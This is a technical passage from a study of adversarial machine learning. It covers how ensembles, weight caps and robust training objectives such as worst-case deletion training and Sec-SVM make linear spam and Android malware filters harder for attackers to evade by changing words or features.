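g(\mathbf{x}) &= \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(w_0^{(j)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i^{(j)}x_i\right)\\
&= \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} w_0^{(j)}}_{\bar w_0} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\underbrace{\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} w_i^{(j)}\right)}_{\bar w_i}x_i .
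\end{aligned}
$$

The second line only changes the order of addition, so the designer can compute the average weights once, discard the members and run the result as a single filter. Training takes $M$ times as long, but checking a message takes no longer than with one filter.

The spammer benefits from the same simplification. Anyone who knows the average weights can sort them and use the greedy attack as on any other linear filter, without fooling every member. The popular argument that an ensemble is safer because a spammer must defeat several classifiers therefore does not apply here. Suppose three members give a message scores of 6, 1 and 2, for an average of 3, and one word has weights of 0, 5 and 5 in them. Deleting that word changes the scores to 6, −4 and −3. The average falls to −0.33 and the message gets through, although the first member still rates it as spam. Lowd and Meek's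 proof about attackers who can only submit messages and see verdicts also covers the averaged filter.

Any security gain has to come from the averaged weights themselves. There is one guarantee about them, which follows from the fact that an average cannot exceed the average of the largest values:

$$\max_i |\bar w_i| \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\max_i |w_i^{(j)}|.$$

The two sides are equal only if the members have the same heaviest word and agree on the sign of its weight. If they have different heaviest words, averaging lowers the largest weight. But it may also lower the scores of spam messages, and then the spammer doesn't have to reduce them as much to evade the filter.

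Sutton and colleagues had noted the same identity for one of their four ways of combining models, which multiplies the members' probabilities together. For logistic regression, this amounts to averaging scores. They pointed out that training a single model on all the features could in principle have found the same weights. Averaging is therefore only a different way of choosing among the linear filters that were already available. This does not apply to ensembles whose members vote, because counting votes does not reduce to adding up one weight per word.

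### Bagging and random subspaces on real email

In *Multiple classifier systems under attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) began testing whether the two methods produce more even weights and filters that are harder to evade. In a longer article the same year, Biggio and colleagues extended the tests to more ensembles and to SpamAssassin. They used TREC 2007, a public collection of emails from April to July 2007. They kept the emails in order of arrival, training on the first 20,000 and testing on the next 20,000, which is closer to how a real filter operates than the random sampling Zhang and colleagues later used on the same collection.

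Biggio and colleagues' text filters checked for 20,000 words, selected by how much each one revealed about whether a training message was spam. They trained one filter with logistic regression and one with an SVM, then built ensembles of 5, 10 and 20 members with each method. Random subspace members used 30, 50 or 80 percent of the words, while bagging members used samples 30, 50 or 100 percent as large as the training set. They built each of the resulting 18 ensembles per learning method five times, with fresh random draws.

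They measured performance with AUC10%. As a filter's threshold falls, it catches more spam but also flags more legitimate mail by mistake. The detection curve plots the share of spam caught, $TP$, against the share of legitimate mail flagged, $FP$, and AUC10% is the area under the part where no more than 10 percent of legitimate mail is lost:

$$\text{AUC}_{10\%} = \int_0^{0.1} TP(FP)\, dFP.$$

A perfect filter gets 0.1, and one that scores messages at random gets 0.005. Multiplying the figure by 10 gives the average share of spam caught over that range, so 0.08 means 80 percent. The measure does not depend on the threshold a filter uses, which makes it a fair way to compare filters with weights on different scales.

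| | Single filter | Nine random subspace ensembles | Nine bagging ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression: evenness | 0.309 | 0.258 to 0.342 | 0.330 to 0.346 |
| Logistic regression: AUC10% | 0.0994 | 0.0996 | 0.0996 to 0.0997 |
| SVM: evenness | 0.233 | 0.192 to 0.251 | 0.252 to 0.274 |
| SVM: AUC10% | 0.0993 | 0.0992 to 0.0994 | 0.0995 to 0.0997 |

These figures are for unaltered mail. Bagging made the weights more even in every case, but only slightly, by at most 0.037 for logistic regression and 0.041 for the SVM on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching from an SVM to logistic regression had a bigger effect than any ensemble, since the single logistic regression filter had more even weights than the best SVM ensemble. Bagging also improved ordinary accuracy, with the best ensembles reducing the average share of spam missed from about 0.6 or 0.7 percent to 0.3 percent, so it might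 be worth using even without an attacker in mind.

Small random subspace ensembles sometimes made the weights less even. With logistic regression, evenness was lowest, at 0.258, for an ensemble of five members with 30 percent of the words each. It rose to 0.311 with 10 members and 0.335 with 20. This fits the calculation above, in which five such members leave about 3,400 of the 20,000 words unused and 20 members leave about 16. For bagging, smaller samples gave more even weights with the SVM and made no consistent difference with logistic regression.

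Previously collected spam can't be used to measure how well a new filter would resist evasion, because its senders were trying to get past the filters in use at the time. Biggio and colleagues therefore simulated attacks on every spam message in the test set, allowing up to a fixed number of changes per message. In the worst-case attack, bagging made both the logistic regression filter and the SVM harder to evade in every ensemble they tried. Random subspaces helped logistic regression slightly, except in ensembles of five, where they had also done the least to even out the feature weights.

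Random subspaces never made the SVM more robust to the worst-case attack, even when they made its weights more even. The most even of these ensembles, with 20 members each trained on 30 percent of the words, had an evenness of 0.251. Bagging with 20 full-size samples had an evenness of 0.252 and did improve robustness, so evenness can't fully explain why bagging helped. Bagging may also have given spam messages higher starting scores relative to legitimate mail, or moved weight to words that occur more often in spam.

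Among the other ensembles, those with more even weights were mostly more robust, which Biggio and colleagues took as support for Kołcz and Teo's idea. Zhang and colleagues later found almost no correlation, but this does not necessarily contradict the earlier result, because they compared filters trained in the same way, whereas Biggio and colleagues compared different training procedures. Biggio and colleagues' five repeats of the random draws show how much the ensembles varied, but all used the same mail collection and the same split into training and test messages, so the results could differ for another company's or person's email.

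### Less knowledge, many more changes

The other two attacks used the same procedure but scrambled the ranking of words. For partial knowledge, Biggio and colleagues made half as many random swaps in the ranking as there were words, and for no knowledge they shuffled all of it. Even then the spammer had some help, because the procedure still distinguished good words from bad ones and never made a change that raised the score.

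For logistic regression, alone or in an ensemble, the number of changed words needed to bring AUC10% down to 0.08 was:

| What the spammer knew about the ranking | Changed words per message |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fewer than 20 |
| Part of it | More than 60 |
| Nothing | More than 400 |

A spammer who knew only part of the ranking needed at least three times as many changes to evade the filter as one who knew all of it, and a spammer who knew none of it needed more than 20 times as many. Bagging and random subspaces made far less difference. With full knowledge, the spammer needed fewer than 20 changes to evade either a single filter or an ensemble.

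The factor of three may partly reflect how the experiment defined partial knowledge. If each swap picks its two words independently, about 37 percent of the words stay in place. A spammer working down the scrambled list would find roughly one heavily weighted word in every three, and so would need about three times as many changes. A real spammer would probably make different errors, because a surrogate filter trained on similar mail tends to get the most obvious words right and the weaker ones wrong. Such a surrogate could be much more useful than a randomly scrambled list.

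When the attacker had only partial knowledge, both ensemble methods still slightly improved logistic regression, but only bagging improved the SVM. With a fully shuffled ranking, both methods improved both filters. Biggio and colleagues reported results for these weaker attacks only for ensembles of 10 classifiers, each trained on either half the words or a sample half the size of the training set.

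Spreading a filter's weights evenly and keeping them secret partly substitute for each other. In the previous section's example of two small filters with six spam words each, a spammer who knows the uneven filter's weights needs only two deletions, but one who deletes words in random order needs 4.3 on average, because the heavily weighted words may come late. The even filter takes five deletions in any order, so knowing its weights doesn't help the spammer. Spreading weight therefore mainly protects a filter against a spammer who has learned which words matter, and a designer who could keep the weights secret would gain less from it.

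### SpamAssassin's hand-tuned weights

The second set of experiments used SpamAssassin 3.2.5, whose developers had already adjusted its weights by hand. Biggio and colleagues first dropped about half of the filter's tests because no message in TREC 2007 triggered them, leaving 549. They trained SpamAssassin's built-in text classifier on the first 10,000 emails, set new weights for the remaining tests using the next 20,000, and measured the results on the 20,000 after that.

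| How the weights were set | Evenness | AUC10% | Average share of spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin defaults | 0.601 | 0.0974 | 2.6% |
| Logistic regression, single | 0.200 | 0.0984 | 1.6% |
| Logistic regression, most even bagging ensemble | 0.206 | 0.0983 | 1.7% |
| Logistic regression, most even random subspace ensemble | 0.287 | 0.0977 | 2.3% |
| SVM, single | 0.147 | 0.0983 | 1.7% |
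| SVM, most even bagging ensemble | 0.162 | 0.0985 | 1.5% |
| SVM, most even random subspace ensemble | 0.434 | 0.0968 | 3.2% |

The last column is 100 percent minus the average share caught, for unaltered mail and false alarm rates up to 10 percent.

On this task the ranking of the two ensemble methods reversed. Random subspaces made the weights more even in every ensemble and almost always made the filter harder to evade in the worst case, while bagging performed about the same as a single filter. Biggio and colleagues attribute this to nine tests based on the text classifier's output, which were far more informative than the rest. Training on all 549 tests put most of the weight on those nine. A bagging member always has all nine, whichever messages it trains on. A random subspace member with 30 percent of the tests has fewer than three of the nine on average, and about one member in 25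 has none, so training has to put more weight on the other tests.

That explanation also fits the effect of subset size. The smallest subsets generally produced the most even weights for SpamAssassin, but the least even ones for the filter with 20,000 words when the ensemble had only a few members. A word filter has many fairly strong words, and a small subset will usually contain some of them. SpamAssassin had a handful of dominant tests, which small subsets were the most likely to exclude. A designer would therefore need to check how the weights are distributed before choosing between the two methods, and no single setting worked best for both kinds of filter.

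Making the weights more even reduced accuracy. The most even SVM ensemble missed 3.2 percent of unaltered spam on average, nearly twice as much as the single SVM. Another random subspace ensemble, with 10 members instead of 20, had an evenness of 0.394 and missed 4.8 percent. Logistic regression lost less accuracy, but its weights did not become as even as the SVM's. The word filter ensembles had lost almost no accuracy, probably because 20,000 words include many near-substitutes for any strong word. SpamAssassin's other tests were poor substitutes for its text classifier.

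The default weights were by far the most even. With them, the filter missed 2.6 percent of spam, against 1.6 percent with logistic regression, and Biggio and colleagues concluded that the developers had given up some accuracy for robustness. But part of the difference may exist because the developers chose weights to suit many users' mail, while the learned filters were trained on messages that arrived at the same place just before the test mail.

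In the worst-case attack, the default weights were much more robust than either single filter or any bagging ensemble. But when the spammer could make many changes, the random subspace ensembles matched the default weights and sometimes did better, even though none had an evenness above 0.434. An automatic procedure could thus produce a filter roughly as robust as one adjusted by hand over years, though only against larger numbers of changes and with some loss of accuracy.

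The hand-tuned default weights lost their advantage against less informed spammers. When the spammer had partial knowledge, the single logistic regression and SVM filters were about as robust as the defaults, and when the ranking was completely shuffled, they were more robust. Random subspaces with the SVM was the only ensemble that gave a significant improvement in these two attacks. A spammer who doesn't know about the nine dominant tests will seldom change them early, so weights that are vulnerable in the worst case can hold up well against guesswork.

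These counts of changes are harder to interpret than those for word filters because the simulation treats every SpamAssassin test as equally easy to switch on or off. Fixing a malformed header might take a spammer one edit to the mailing software, but changing the text classifier's output could require dozens of added words. The worst-case attack may therefore overstate both how easily a spammer could exploit the nine dominant tests and how much it helps to spread weight away from them.

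A later test on malicious Android apps used a much larger ensemble. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, averaged 50 SVMs, each trained on 80 percent of the sample apps and half of the 10,000 features. On unaltered apps the ensemble was the most accurate classifier in the comparison, catching more than 96 percent of malware while flagging 1 percent of harmless apps. Its largest weight was about 1, compared with 2.5 for a single SVM. But averaging affected some heavy features much more than others. The share of total weight on a call that displays the text of a phone message fell from 0.25 to 0.05 percent, while the share on a permission to use stored credentials fell from 0.18 to 0.13 percent. The share on a call that looks up the phone's network operator rose slightly, from 0.17 to 0.19 percent. An SVM trained with explicit limits on every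 weight had a largest weight of only 0.5, and it withstood the worst-case attack much better than the ensemble.

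## Training filters to withstand deleted words

Bagging and random subspaces even out a filter's weights only as a side effect of resampling. A more direct method is to include the spammer's changes in the training loss. Training then penalises the filter for relying too heavily on a few words, before any spammer has exploited that weakness.

### The loss after the worst K deletions

The standard SVM is the usual starting point. Let $y$ be 1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, so that $y\,g(\mathbf{x})$ is positive when the filter classifies a message correctly. Training minimises

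$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j w_j^2 + C\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y_i\,g(\mathbf{x}_i)\bigr).$$

The first term penalises large weights. The second adds up the hinge loss of each message, which is zero if the score is at least 1 point on the correct side of the threshold and otherwise equals the shortfall. The constant $C$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Globerson and Roweis replaced each message's loss with the worst loss it could have after an adversary deleted $K$ of its words. Deleting word $j$ lowers $y\,g(\mathbf{x})$ by $y\,w_j x_j$, so the adversary deletes the $K$ words for which this value is largest. If those values add up to $s_i$, the message's worst-case loss is

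$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y_i\,g(\mathbf{x}_i) + s_i\bigr).$$

This is the greedy attack, limited to deletions and built into the training. The table shows its effect on the earlier example of two filters, each with six spam words and a bias of −2. One filter's weights are 3, 1.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other's are all 1.

| Words deleted (K) | Uneven filter: score left | Uneven filter: loss | Even filter: score left | Even filter: loss |
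|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.1 | 2.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 1 |

The ordinary hinge loss, in the first row, is zero for both filters. With $K = 2$, the loss rises to 1.5 for the uneven filter and stays at zero for the even one.

The adversary in this method also deletes words from legitimate mail, where deleting good words does the most damage. A spammer can't edit other people's mail, but words can disappear from it for ordinary reasons, and Globerson and Roweis wanted to guard against that too. These deletions also discourage the filter from giving a very large weight to any one good word, which a spammer could insert. But the method does not simulate insertion, so it offers no direct protection against a long list of added good words.

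### Turning the search into a quadratic program

Trying every set of deletions is impractical, because with 57 features and $K = 10$ there are about 43 billion sets for each message. Sorting finds the worst set quickly when the weights are fixed, but training keeps changing the weights, and the worst set changes with them.

Globerson and Roweis removed the search in two steps. They first let the adversary delete fractions of words, as long as the fractions added up to $K$. This gives the adversary no extra power, because moving a fraction from a weaker word to a stronger one never does less damage. They then used duality, a standard technique that rewrites the maximum in a problem of this kind as a minimum with the same value:

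$$s_i = \min_{z,\;v_j \ge 0}\Bigl(Kz + \sum_j v_j\Bigr)\quad\text{where } z + v_j \ge y_i\,w_j x_{ij}\text{ for every } j.$$

The total counts $z$ once for each of the $K$ deletions, then adds $v_j$ for each word that contributes more than $z$, where $v_j$ is the excess over $z$. For the uneven filter with $K = 2$, setting $z = 1$ leaves excesses of 2 and 0.5, so the total is 2 + 2 + 0.5 = 4.5. That equals 3 + 1.5, the damage from deleting the two strongest words. Setting $z = 2$ gives a total of 5 and $z = 0.4$ gives 4.7, and no value of $z$ gives less than 4.5.

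Since training also looks for a minimum, the two searches can merge into one:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \frac{1}{2}\sum_j w_j^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i\\
\text{where}\quad & \xi_i \ge 1 - y_i\,g(\mathbf{x}_i) + Kz_i + \sum_j v_{ij},\\
& z_i + v_{ij} \ge y_i\,w_j x_{ij},\qquad \xi_i \ge 0,\quad v_{ij} \ge 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

This is a quadratic program, meaning that it minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints, and standard software can solve it exactly. Its drawback is its size, because every word in every message needs its own variable. With 1,000 messages and 1,000 words, there are about a million variables, compared with about 2,000 for an ordinary SVM. Globerson and Roweis considered problems of roughly that size feasible.

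They also considered an adversary who must delete the same words from every message, which is closer to a spammer using one list for a whole campaign. They found no efficient way to train against this weaker adversary unless there were few enough possible lists to try them all.

Globerson, Roweis and two co-authors later described a method for larger problems in a chapter of *Dataset Shift* (Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008). In each round, the program finds the worst deletions for every training message at the current weights, then uses the resulting losses to refine a straight-line approximation of the total loss. It needed at most a few hundred rounds. They note that each message's correction is much like a perceptron's, except that the message has lost its $K$ strongest words. This helps explain why the weights spread out. A word gains no weight from a message in which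 it is already among the $K$ strongest, so weaker words have to make up the difference.

### Missing words at random

Globerson and Roweis tried the method on two email collections. Spambase, a public set of 4,601 emails, has 57 features, mostly word counts. The other collection has 5,000 emails from one researcher's mailbox, with 185 features. On each, they trained on only 50 emails, used 200 more to choose $K$ and the other settings, and tested on 300 emails after deleting up to 50 features from each email.

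On Spambase, the new method made fewer errors than an ordinary SVM even with nothing deleted. Globerson and Roweis thought this might be because the mail had changed over time, or because the SVM had overfitted such a small sample. On the mailbox collection, their method did better than the SVM for up to 20 deletions. Beyond that, neither filter did better than calling every message legitimate.

However, the deletions in these tests were random. Dekel and Shamir (2008), who followed the same procedure in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, describe it as deleting non-zero features uniformly at random from each test message. Most random deletions remove words that matter little, whereas a spammer would start with the ones that matter most. The experiments therefore show that the filter tolerated missing words, but not that it would resist an attack. The emails used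 to choose the settings had also lost as many features as the test emails, so the designer effectively knew how many deletions to expect.

The chapter in *Dataset Shift* reports a larger test with no artificial deletions. The filters were trained on 4,000 emails from one inbox and tested on 7,500 from three others, using a dictionary of 206,908 words. The ordinary SVM classified 77.20 percent of the test mail correctly. Worst-case deletion training, with $K = 14$, raised this to 86.63 percent, reducing errors by about two fifths. Spreading the weights therefore seems to help a filter trained on one person's mail work on another's, where some of the informative words are missing. The chapter warns that the method can reduce accuracy when test mail closely resembles training mail, and suggests including $K = 0$, the ordinary SVM, among the settings to try.

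### A limit on every weight

The quadratic program still contains the SVM's penalty on squared weights, which can leave a lot of weight on one very informative word. In a longer version of *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009) replaced the penalty with a cap of $B$ on the absolute value of each weight.

Their method allows some features to be more valuable than others, and limits the total value that the adversary can delete. In the simplest case, all $n$ features have equal value and the adversary can delete up to $N$ of them, leaving at least $P = n - N$. Training then minimises the average shortfall $\xi_i$, where for every set $J$ of features that might survive in message $i$,

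$$y_i\Bigl(w_0 + \sum_{j\in J} w_j x_{ij}\Bigr) \ge \frac{|J|}{P} - \xi_i, \qquad |w_j| \le B, \qquad \xi_i \ge 0.$$

The message must be at least 1 point on the correct side of the threshold after the worst allowed damage, and further away if more features survive. Because everything here is linear, this is a linear program. It starts with a huge number of constraints, one for each message and surviving set, but duality again reduces it to a manageable size. When the values are equal, the smaller program gives exactly the same answer as the original.

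Solving the linear program takes time that grows with the square of the number of features, and for one collection of digit images it required a server with 16 GB of memory. Dekel and colleagues therefore also adapted the perceptron:

1. Take the next training message and remove the features whose deletion would do the most damage at the current weights, up to the limit.
2. If the remaining features leave the message short of the required score, shift their weights by a fixed step towards the right answer.
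3. Reset any weight above $B$ to $B$, and any weight below $-B$ to $-B$.
4. After the last message, use the average of the weights from the whole run.

This method needs only one message in memory at a time. It was usually about as accurate as the linear program, though somewhat less accurate when features were deleted and more accurate when random noise replaced them.

Dekel and colleagues also proved that, with high probability, the perceptron's average worst-case loss on future messages would be close to the lowest any filter under the same cap could achieve. The allowance for chance in the proof is at least $\sqrt{2n/m}$ for $n$ features and $m$ training messages. For a filter with as many words as training messages, the allowance is above 1.4. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the guarantee has no practical value in that case.

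To illustrate the danger of concentrated weights, Dekel and colleagues generated 1,000 examples with 20 ordinary features and flipped each label with a probability of 0.2. They then added two features that copied the label. With one copy deleted from the test data, neither an ordinary SVM nor their linear program made any errors. With both deleted, the SVM, which had put practically all its weight on the copies, had an error rate of 0.477, almost as bad as guessing. The linear program's rate was 0.22, close to the best possible rate of about 0.2 given the flipped labels. But the test was set up to favour the linear program, because the researchers specified in advance that the two copies were ten times as valuable as the other features and allowed for the loss of exactly that much value.

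On Spambase, the only email collection in the study, they used an adversary who knew the weights and deleted the most useful features first. Both of their methods beat the ordinary SVM, but neither did detectably better than Globerson and Roweis's worst-case deletion training, in the faster form that Teo and colleagues had developed. In the 2008 version, Dekel and Shamir had found a clear advantage for the cap on the same collection, but they had used 50 training emails and deleted features at random.

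Dekel and colleagues attributed the tie to Spambase's features, which they thought were not redundant enough for the cap to help. Their methods were clearly better on images of handwritten digits, which had 256 or 784 pixels as features. A spam filter that uses thousands of words as features has many near-substitutes for any one word, so it might benefit more than the Spambase filters did, but they did not test one. Their adversary also deleted features from legitimate mail, which no spammer could do, so the measured error rates are higher than a real attack of the same size would cause. They expected a robust filter to last longer against spammers before it needed replacing.

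### Matching the penalty to the attacker

The case for capping the largest weight depends on what kind of change is cheap for the attacker. Suppose the attacker lowers each feature $j$ by an amount $u_j$, which may be negative, so that the score falls by $\sum_j w_j u_j$. If the total amount of change is limited to $k$, then

$$\sum_j w_j u_j \;\le\; \max_j |w_j| \sum_j |u_j| \;\le\; k\,\max_j |w_j|.$$

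The attacker reaches this maximum by spending the whole allowance on the feature with the heaviest weight. If instead the straight-line distance between the original and the altered message is limited to $r$, then

$$\sum_j w_j u_j \;\le\; r\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

The second attacker's best attack changes every feature slightly, in proportion to its weight. The designer should therefore keep the largest weight small against the first attacker and the sum of the squared weights small against the second. In each case, the measure that limits the attacker's changes and the measure of the weights form a pair of dual norms.

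Demontis and colleagues, in their study of security and sparsity, connected this to training through a theorem that Xu and colleagues published in 2009. Suppose an adversary can make changes of total size $c$, divided among all the training messages, and no linear filter can separate the spam from the legitimate mail perfectly. There is then always a message whose hinge loss will rise with any further damage. Making all the changes to that message raises the total loss by $c$ times a measure of the weights' size that depends on the kind of attack, and no other division does more harm. Training against this adversary is therefore the same as ordinary training with that measure as the penalty. The penalty is the largest weight if the attacker makes a few large changes, and the square root of the sum of the squared weights if the attacker makes many small ones. The second penalty leads to the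 standard SVM.

The two penalties can favour different filters. A filter with a single weight of 2 has a sum of squares of 4, and one with five weights of 1 has a sum of 5, so if both fit the training mail equally well, the standard SVM favours the filter that relies on one word. A penalty on the largest weight favours the five-word filter, whose largest weight is 1 rather than 2. The standard SVM's penalty guards against many small changes, such as an attacker slightly altering every pixel of a photograph without anyone noticing. This is the wrong kind of attack to guard against in spam, because a spammer has to remove or misspell whole words.

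For yes-or-no features, the formula for the first attacker is too pessimistic, because it lets the attacker use the heaviest word $k$ times. Demontis and colleagues give a tighter version in their Android paper, where the average drop in the score over $K$ changes is at most the average of the $K$ largest absolute weights. That average can't exceed the largest absolute weight. Worst-case deletion training uses the contributions of the $K$ strongest words directly, while a cap on the weights controls only the simpler limit, the largest absolute weight.

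Capping the weights also raises the minimum number of changes a spammer must make, which depends on the message's score divided by the largest weight. Hinge loss pushes training spam to score at least 1. Under a cap of 0.1, a spammer would need at least 11 insertions or deletions to get a message with that score past the filter. New spam may score much closer to the threshold and need fewer.

### The conflict with sparse filters

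A strong penalty on the largest weight tends to give every word a weight of the same size, so the filter has to store and check its whole dictionary. Designers who want a small, fast filter often penalise the sum of the absolute weights instead. Each unit of weight then adds the same penalty, however small the weight is, and training sets a weight to exactly zero if the word isn't useful enough to offset the penalty. A squared penalty adds almost nothing for a tiny weight, so it usually leaves the word in the filter.

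The adjustable compromise that Demontis and colleagues proposed, the octagonal penalty, is

$$(1-\rho)\sum_j |w_j| + \rho\,\max_j |w_j|,$$

where the designer chooses $\rho$ between 0 and 1. Lower values remove more words and higher values keep the largest weight down. The uneven and even filters in the earlier example both have a total weight of 6, so the first part treats them alike. With $\rho = 0.5$, the penalty is 4.5 for the uneven filter and 3.5 for the even one.

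The experiment compared five SVMs that differed only in their penalties, using the TREC 2007 emails. The dictionary was the 200 words that best separated spam from legitimate mail in the first 5,000 emails. Each of five runs used 500 legitimate and 500 spam messages drawn at random, half for training and half for testing. The settings were chosen to maximise the area under the detection curve, plus 0.2 times the ratio of the average weight to the largest, plus 0.1 times the share of weights equal to zero. This rewarded even weights directly, without simulating an attack.

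In the worst-case attack, AUC10% fell most slowly for the SVM that penalised only its largest weight. The octagonal SVM remained reasonably secure while using far fewer words, so a designer could make the filter smaller and keep some of the protection. The experiment was small, with about 250 training messages of each kind, and with only 200 words there were few substitutes across which to spread the weight.

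In one example, an attacker altered a handwritten "9" to make the classifier read it as an "8". The SVMs with the largest-weight and octagonal penalties were harder to fool when the attacker changed a few pixels a lot. When the attacker slightly blurred the whole image, the standard SVM and one that combined its squared penalty with a penalty on absolute weights were harder to fool.

### Anticipating attacks without spreading weight

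These training methods combine two ideas, simulating an attack and evening out the weights, and either could explain the gains. The comparison in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, in which only the two filters with more uniform weights outperformed an ordinary SVM under attack, helps to separate them. All three of the alternatives to the SVM anticipate attacks:

| Learner | How it anticipates attacks | More uniform weights on spam | Harder to evade on spam |
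|---|---|---|---|
| InvarSVM | Trains against the worst changes to a limited number of features, following Globerson, Roweis and Teo | Yes | Yes |
| NashSVM | Looks for a stable outcome between a filter and an attacker who each have their own costs | No | No |
| RNashSVM | Does the same, but both sides choose their moves at random from a range | Yes | Yes |

Each learner was trained on 1,000 of the first 5,000 TREC 2007 emails and tested on about 2,000 of the next 5,000. The attacker knew the weights and switched the words with the largest weights. Performance was the share of spam caught when the filter flagged 1 percent of legitimate mail. The NashSVM result is the most informative because that learner was trained against a simulated attack and still did no better than the ordinary SVM. This suggests that simulating an attack helps against word changes only if it also makes the weights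 more even. The evidence is limited because there were only three learners, and the settings had been chosen for their average performance under this same kind of attack.

The two successful learners also resisted attacks better on malicious PDF files, though they caught slightly fewer unaltered ones.

### Weight limits for Android malware

The best-known filter of this kind checks phone apps. Drebin, an Android malware detector, records whether an app has each of a long list of features, such as permissions, calls to system functions and network addresses, and classifies it with a linear SVM. In their Android paper, Demontis and colleagues kept Drebin's features and its training objective, including the squared penalty, but added a lower and an upper limit for each weight:

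$$w_j^{\text{low}} \le w_j \le w_j^{\text{high}}.$$

The result, Sec-SVM, is the weight-limited SVM that outperformed the averaged ensemble of 50 SVMs. Training starts from random weights within the limits. At each step, the program takes a small random group of apps, adjusts the weights to reduce the loss and resets any that have crossed a limit. It stops when the objective barely changes. The method works with large data sets, and the finished detector runs as fast as the original.

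Separate limits on positive and negative weights are useful because, as with PDF files, attackers can often add features but not remove them. A malicious app can't drop a permission it needs, so a large positive weight on that permission is safe. But a large negative weight on an unused permission would let the attacker disguise the app by requesting it. Separate limits help spam filters less, because spammers can usually both add and disguise words.

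Demontis and colleagues chose the limits that maximised accuracy on unaltered apps plus a constant times accuracy under attack. To measure accuracy under attack, they simulated attackers who knew all the weights, then averaged the results over increasing numbers of changed features. This measures the attacker's success directly, while evenness scores can only approximate it.

The tests of Sec-SVM used attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Some altered nothing, and others ran apps through DexGuard, a commercial tool that scrambles code without targeting any particular detector. A better-informed attacker compared how often each feature appeared in malicious and harmless apps. Of the two strongest attackers, one attacked a surrogate detector and the other knew all the weights of the real one. Sec-SVM withstood attacks on its features better than the original Drebin and earlier secure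 classifiers did, and it had some resistance to DexGuard, but it detected slightly less unaltered malware. Its largest weight was a fifth of the standard SVM's, so the most that one change could subtract from an app's score was also a fifth as large. The tests came before researchers designed attacks specifically for Sec-SVM.

### Equal weights inside a neural network

The same idea can apply to part of a neural network, because each unit in the first layer adds up weighted inputs much as a linear filter does. In *Enhancing Robustness of Neural Networks through Fourier Stabilization*, Raviv, Kelley and colleagues (2021) replaced the weights of selected units with equal-sized ones after training. They recorded each input as 1 or −1 and looked for the weights that would maximise the average distance of all possible inputs from the unit's threshold.

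If $h(\mathbf{x})$ is the unit's original yes-or-no output, also written as 1 or −1, and $v_i$ are the new weights, the problem is to maximise

$$\sum_i \hat h_i v_i \quad\text{where } |v_i| \le 1.$$

Here $\hat h_i$ is the average of $h(\mathbf{x})\,x_i$ over all possible inputs, so it measures how closely the unit's output follows input $i$. The best choice is $v_i = 1$ where $\hat h_i$ is positive and $v_i = -1$ where it is negative. These signs always match those of the original weights, so the designer can set each $v_i$ without training data by keeping the weight's sign and discarding its size.

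Discarding the sizes can also change the unit's answers on unaltered inputs. Raviv and colleagues proved a limit on how often this happens, but they assumed that every combination of inputs is equally likely. Email is very different, because most words are absent from any one message. In practice, they used separate validation data to choose which units to change, changing them one at a time while accuracy stayed above a chosen minimum.

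On two collections of PDF files, the method greatly improved accuracy under attack. The size of an attack was the total change to the inputs, so switching one feature between 1 and −1 counted as 2. In the collection with 135 features, an attack of size 10, or five switches, reduced the ordinary network's accuracy almost to zero. With equal weights in the selected units, accuracy was 70 percent under one type of attack, 60 percent under another, and 98 percent on unaltered files. In the other collection, with 961 features, accuracy under both attacks rose from nearly zero to 60 percent. Neither type of attack is sure to find the most effective changes to a neural network's inputs, so a stronger attack could reduce these figures.

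The method also improved networks already trained on attacked examples. In one case with the larger feature set, accuracy under an attack of size 24 rose from about 20 percent to 80 percent.

The results for text, the closest of these tests to spam filtering, were much weaker. Raviv and colleagues trained a network to detect hate speech in 33,776 social media posts, using the 200 most common words other than function words such as "the". The best improvement they highlight was from 30 to nearly 70 percent, when they allowed accuracy on unaltered posts to fall to 88 percent. That was for an attack of size 1, only half the change needed to switch a single word from present to absent.

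## Ensembles that cannot be reduced to one linear filter

An ensemble that averages the scores of linear filters is itself a linear filter. If each member instead classifies the message separately and the ensemble combines those decisions, there is usually no single list of word weights that gives the same results. The spammer can no longer work down one list of words sorted by weight, and may have to evade several members. The number depends on the rule for combining decisions.

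### Any member, most members or all of them

Under the any-member rule, the ensemble flags a message if at least one member does, so a spammer has to get the message past every member. Let $k_j$ be the smallest number of changes that gets it past member $j$, or 0 if that member doesn't flag it. If no two members check the same word, a change that works against one has no effect on the others, and the spammer needs

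$$k_1 + k_2 + \dots + k_M$$

changes. If the members share words, one deletion can lower several scores at once, and the total can be as low as the largest $k_j$.

False alarms add up in a similar way, because a legitimate message reaches the inbox only if every member passes it. If member $j$ wrongly flags a share $f_j$ of legitimate mail and the members err independently, the ensemble wrongly flags

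$$1 - (1-f_1)(1-f_2)\cdots(1-f_M).$$

Suppose an ensemble flags a message whenever any of its 11 members does, and each member wrongly flags 1 percent of legitimate mail. If the members' mistakes are independent, the ensemble wrongly flags 10.5 percent. To keep the total at 1 percent, each member could wrongly flag only about 0.09 percent. Members often make mistakes on the same odd messages, which lowers the total. The total can never exceed the sum of the members' rates.

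In a majority vote, the spammer only has to get past enough members to break the majority, and can choose the easiest ones. The table compares the rules for three members that share no words. Getting a message past them takes 2, 3 and 6 changes respectively, and each member wrongly flags 1 percent of legitimate mail, independently of the others.

| The ensemble flags a message if | Changes needed | Legitimate mail wrongly flagged |
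|---|---|---|
| Any member flags it | 11 | 2.97% |
| At least two members flag it | 5 | 0.03% |
| All three flag it | 2 | 0.0001% |

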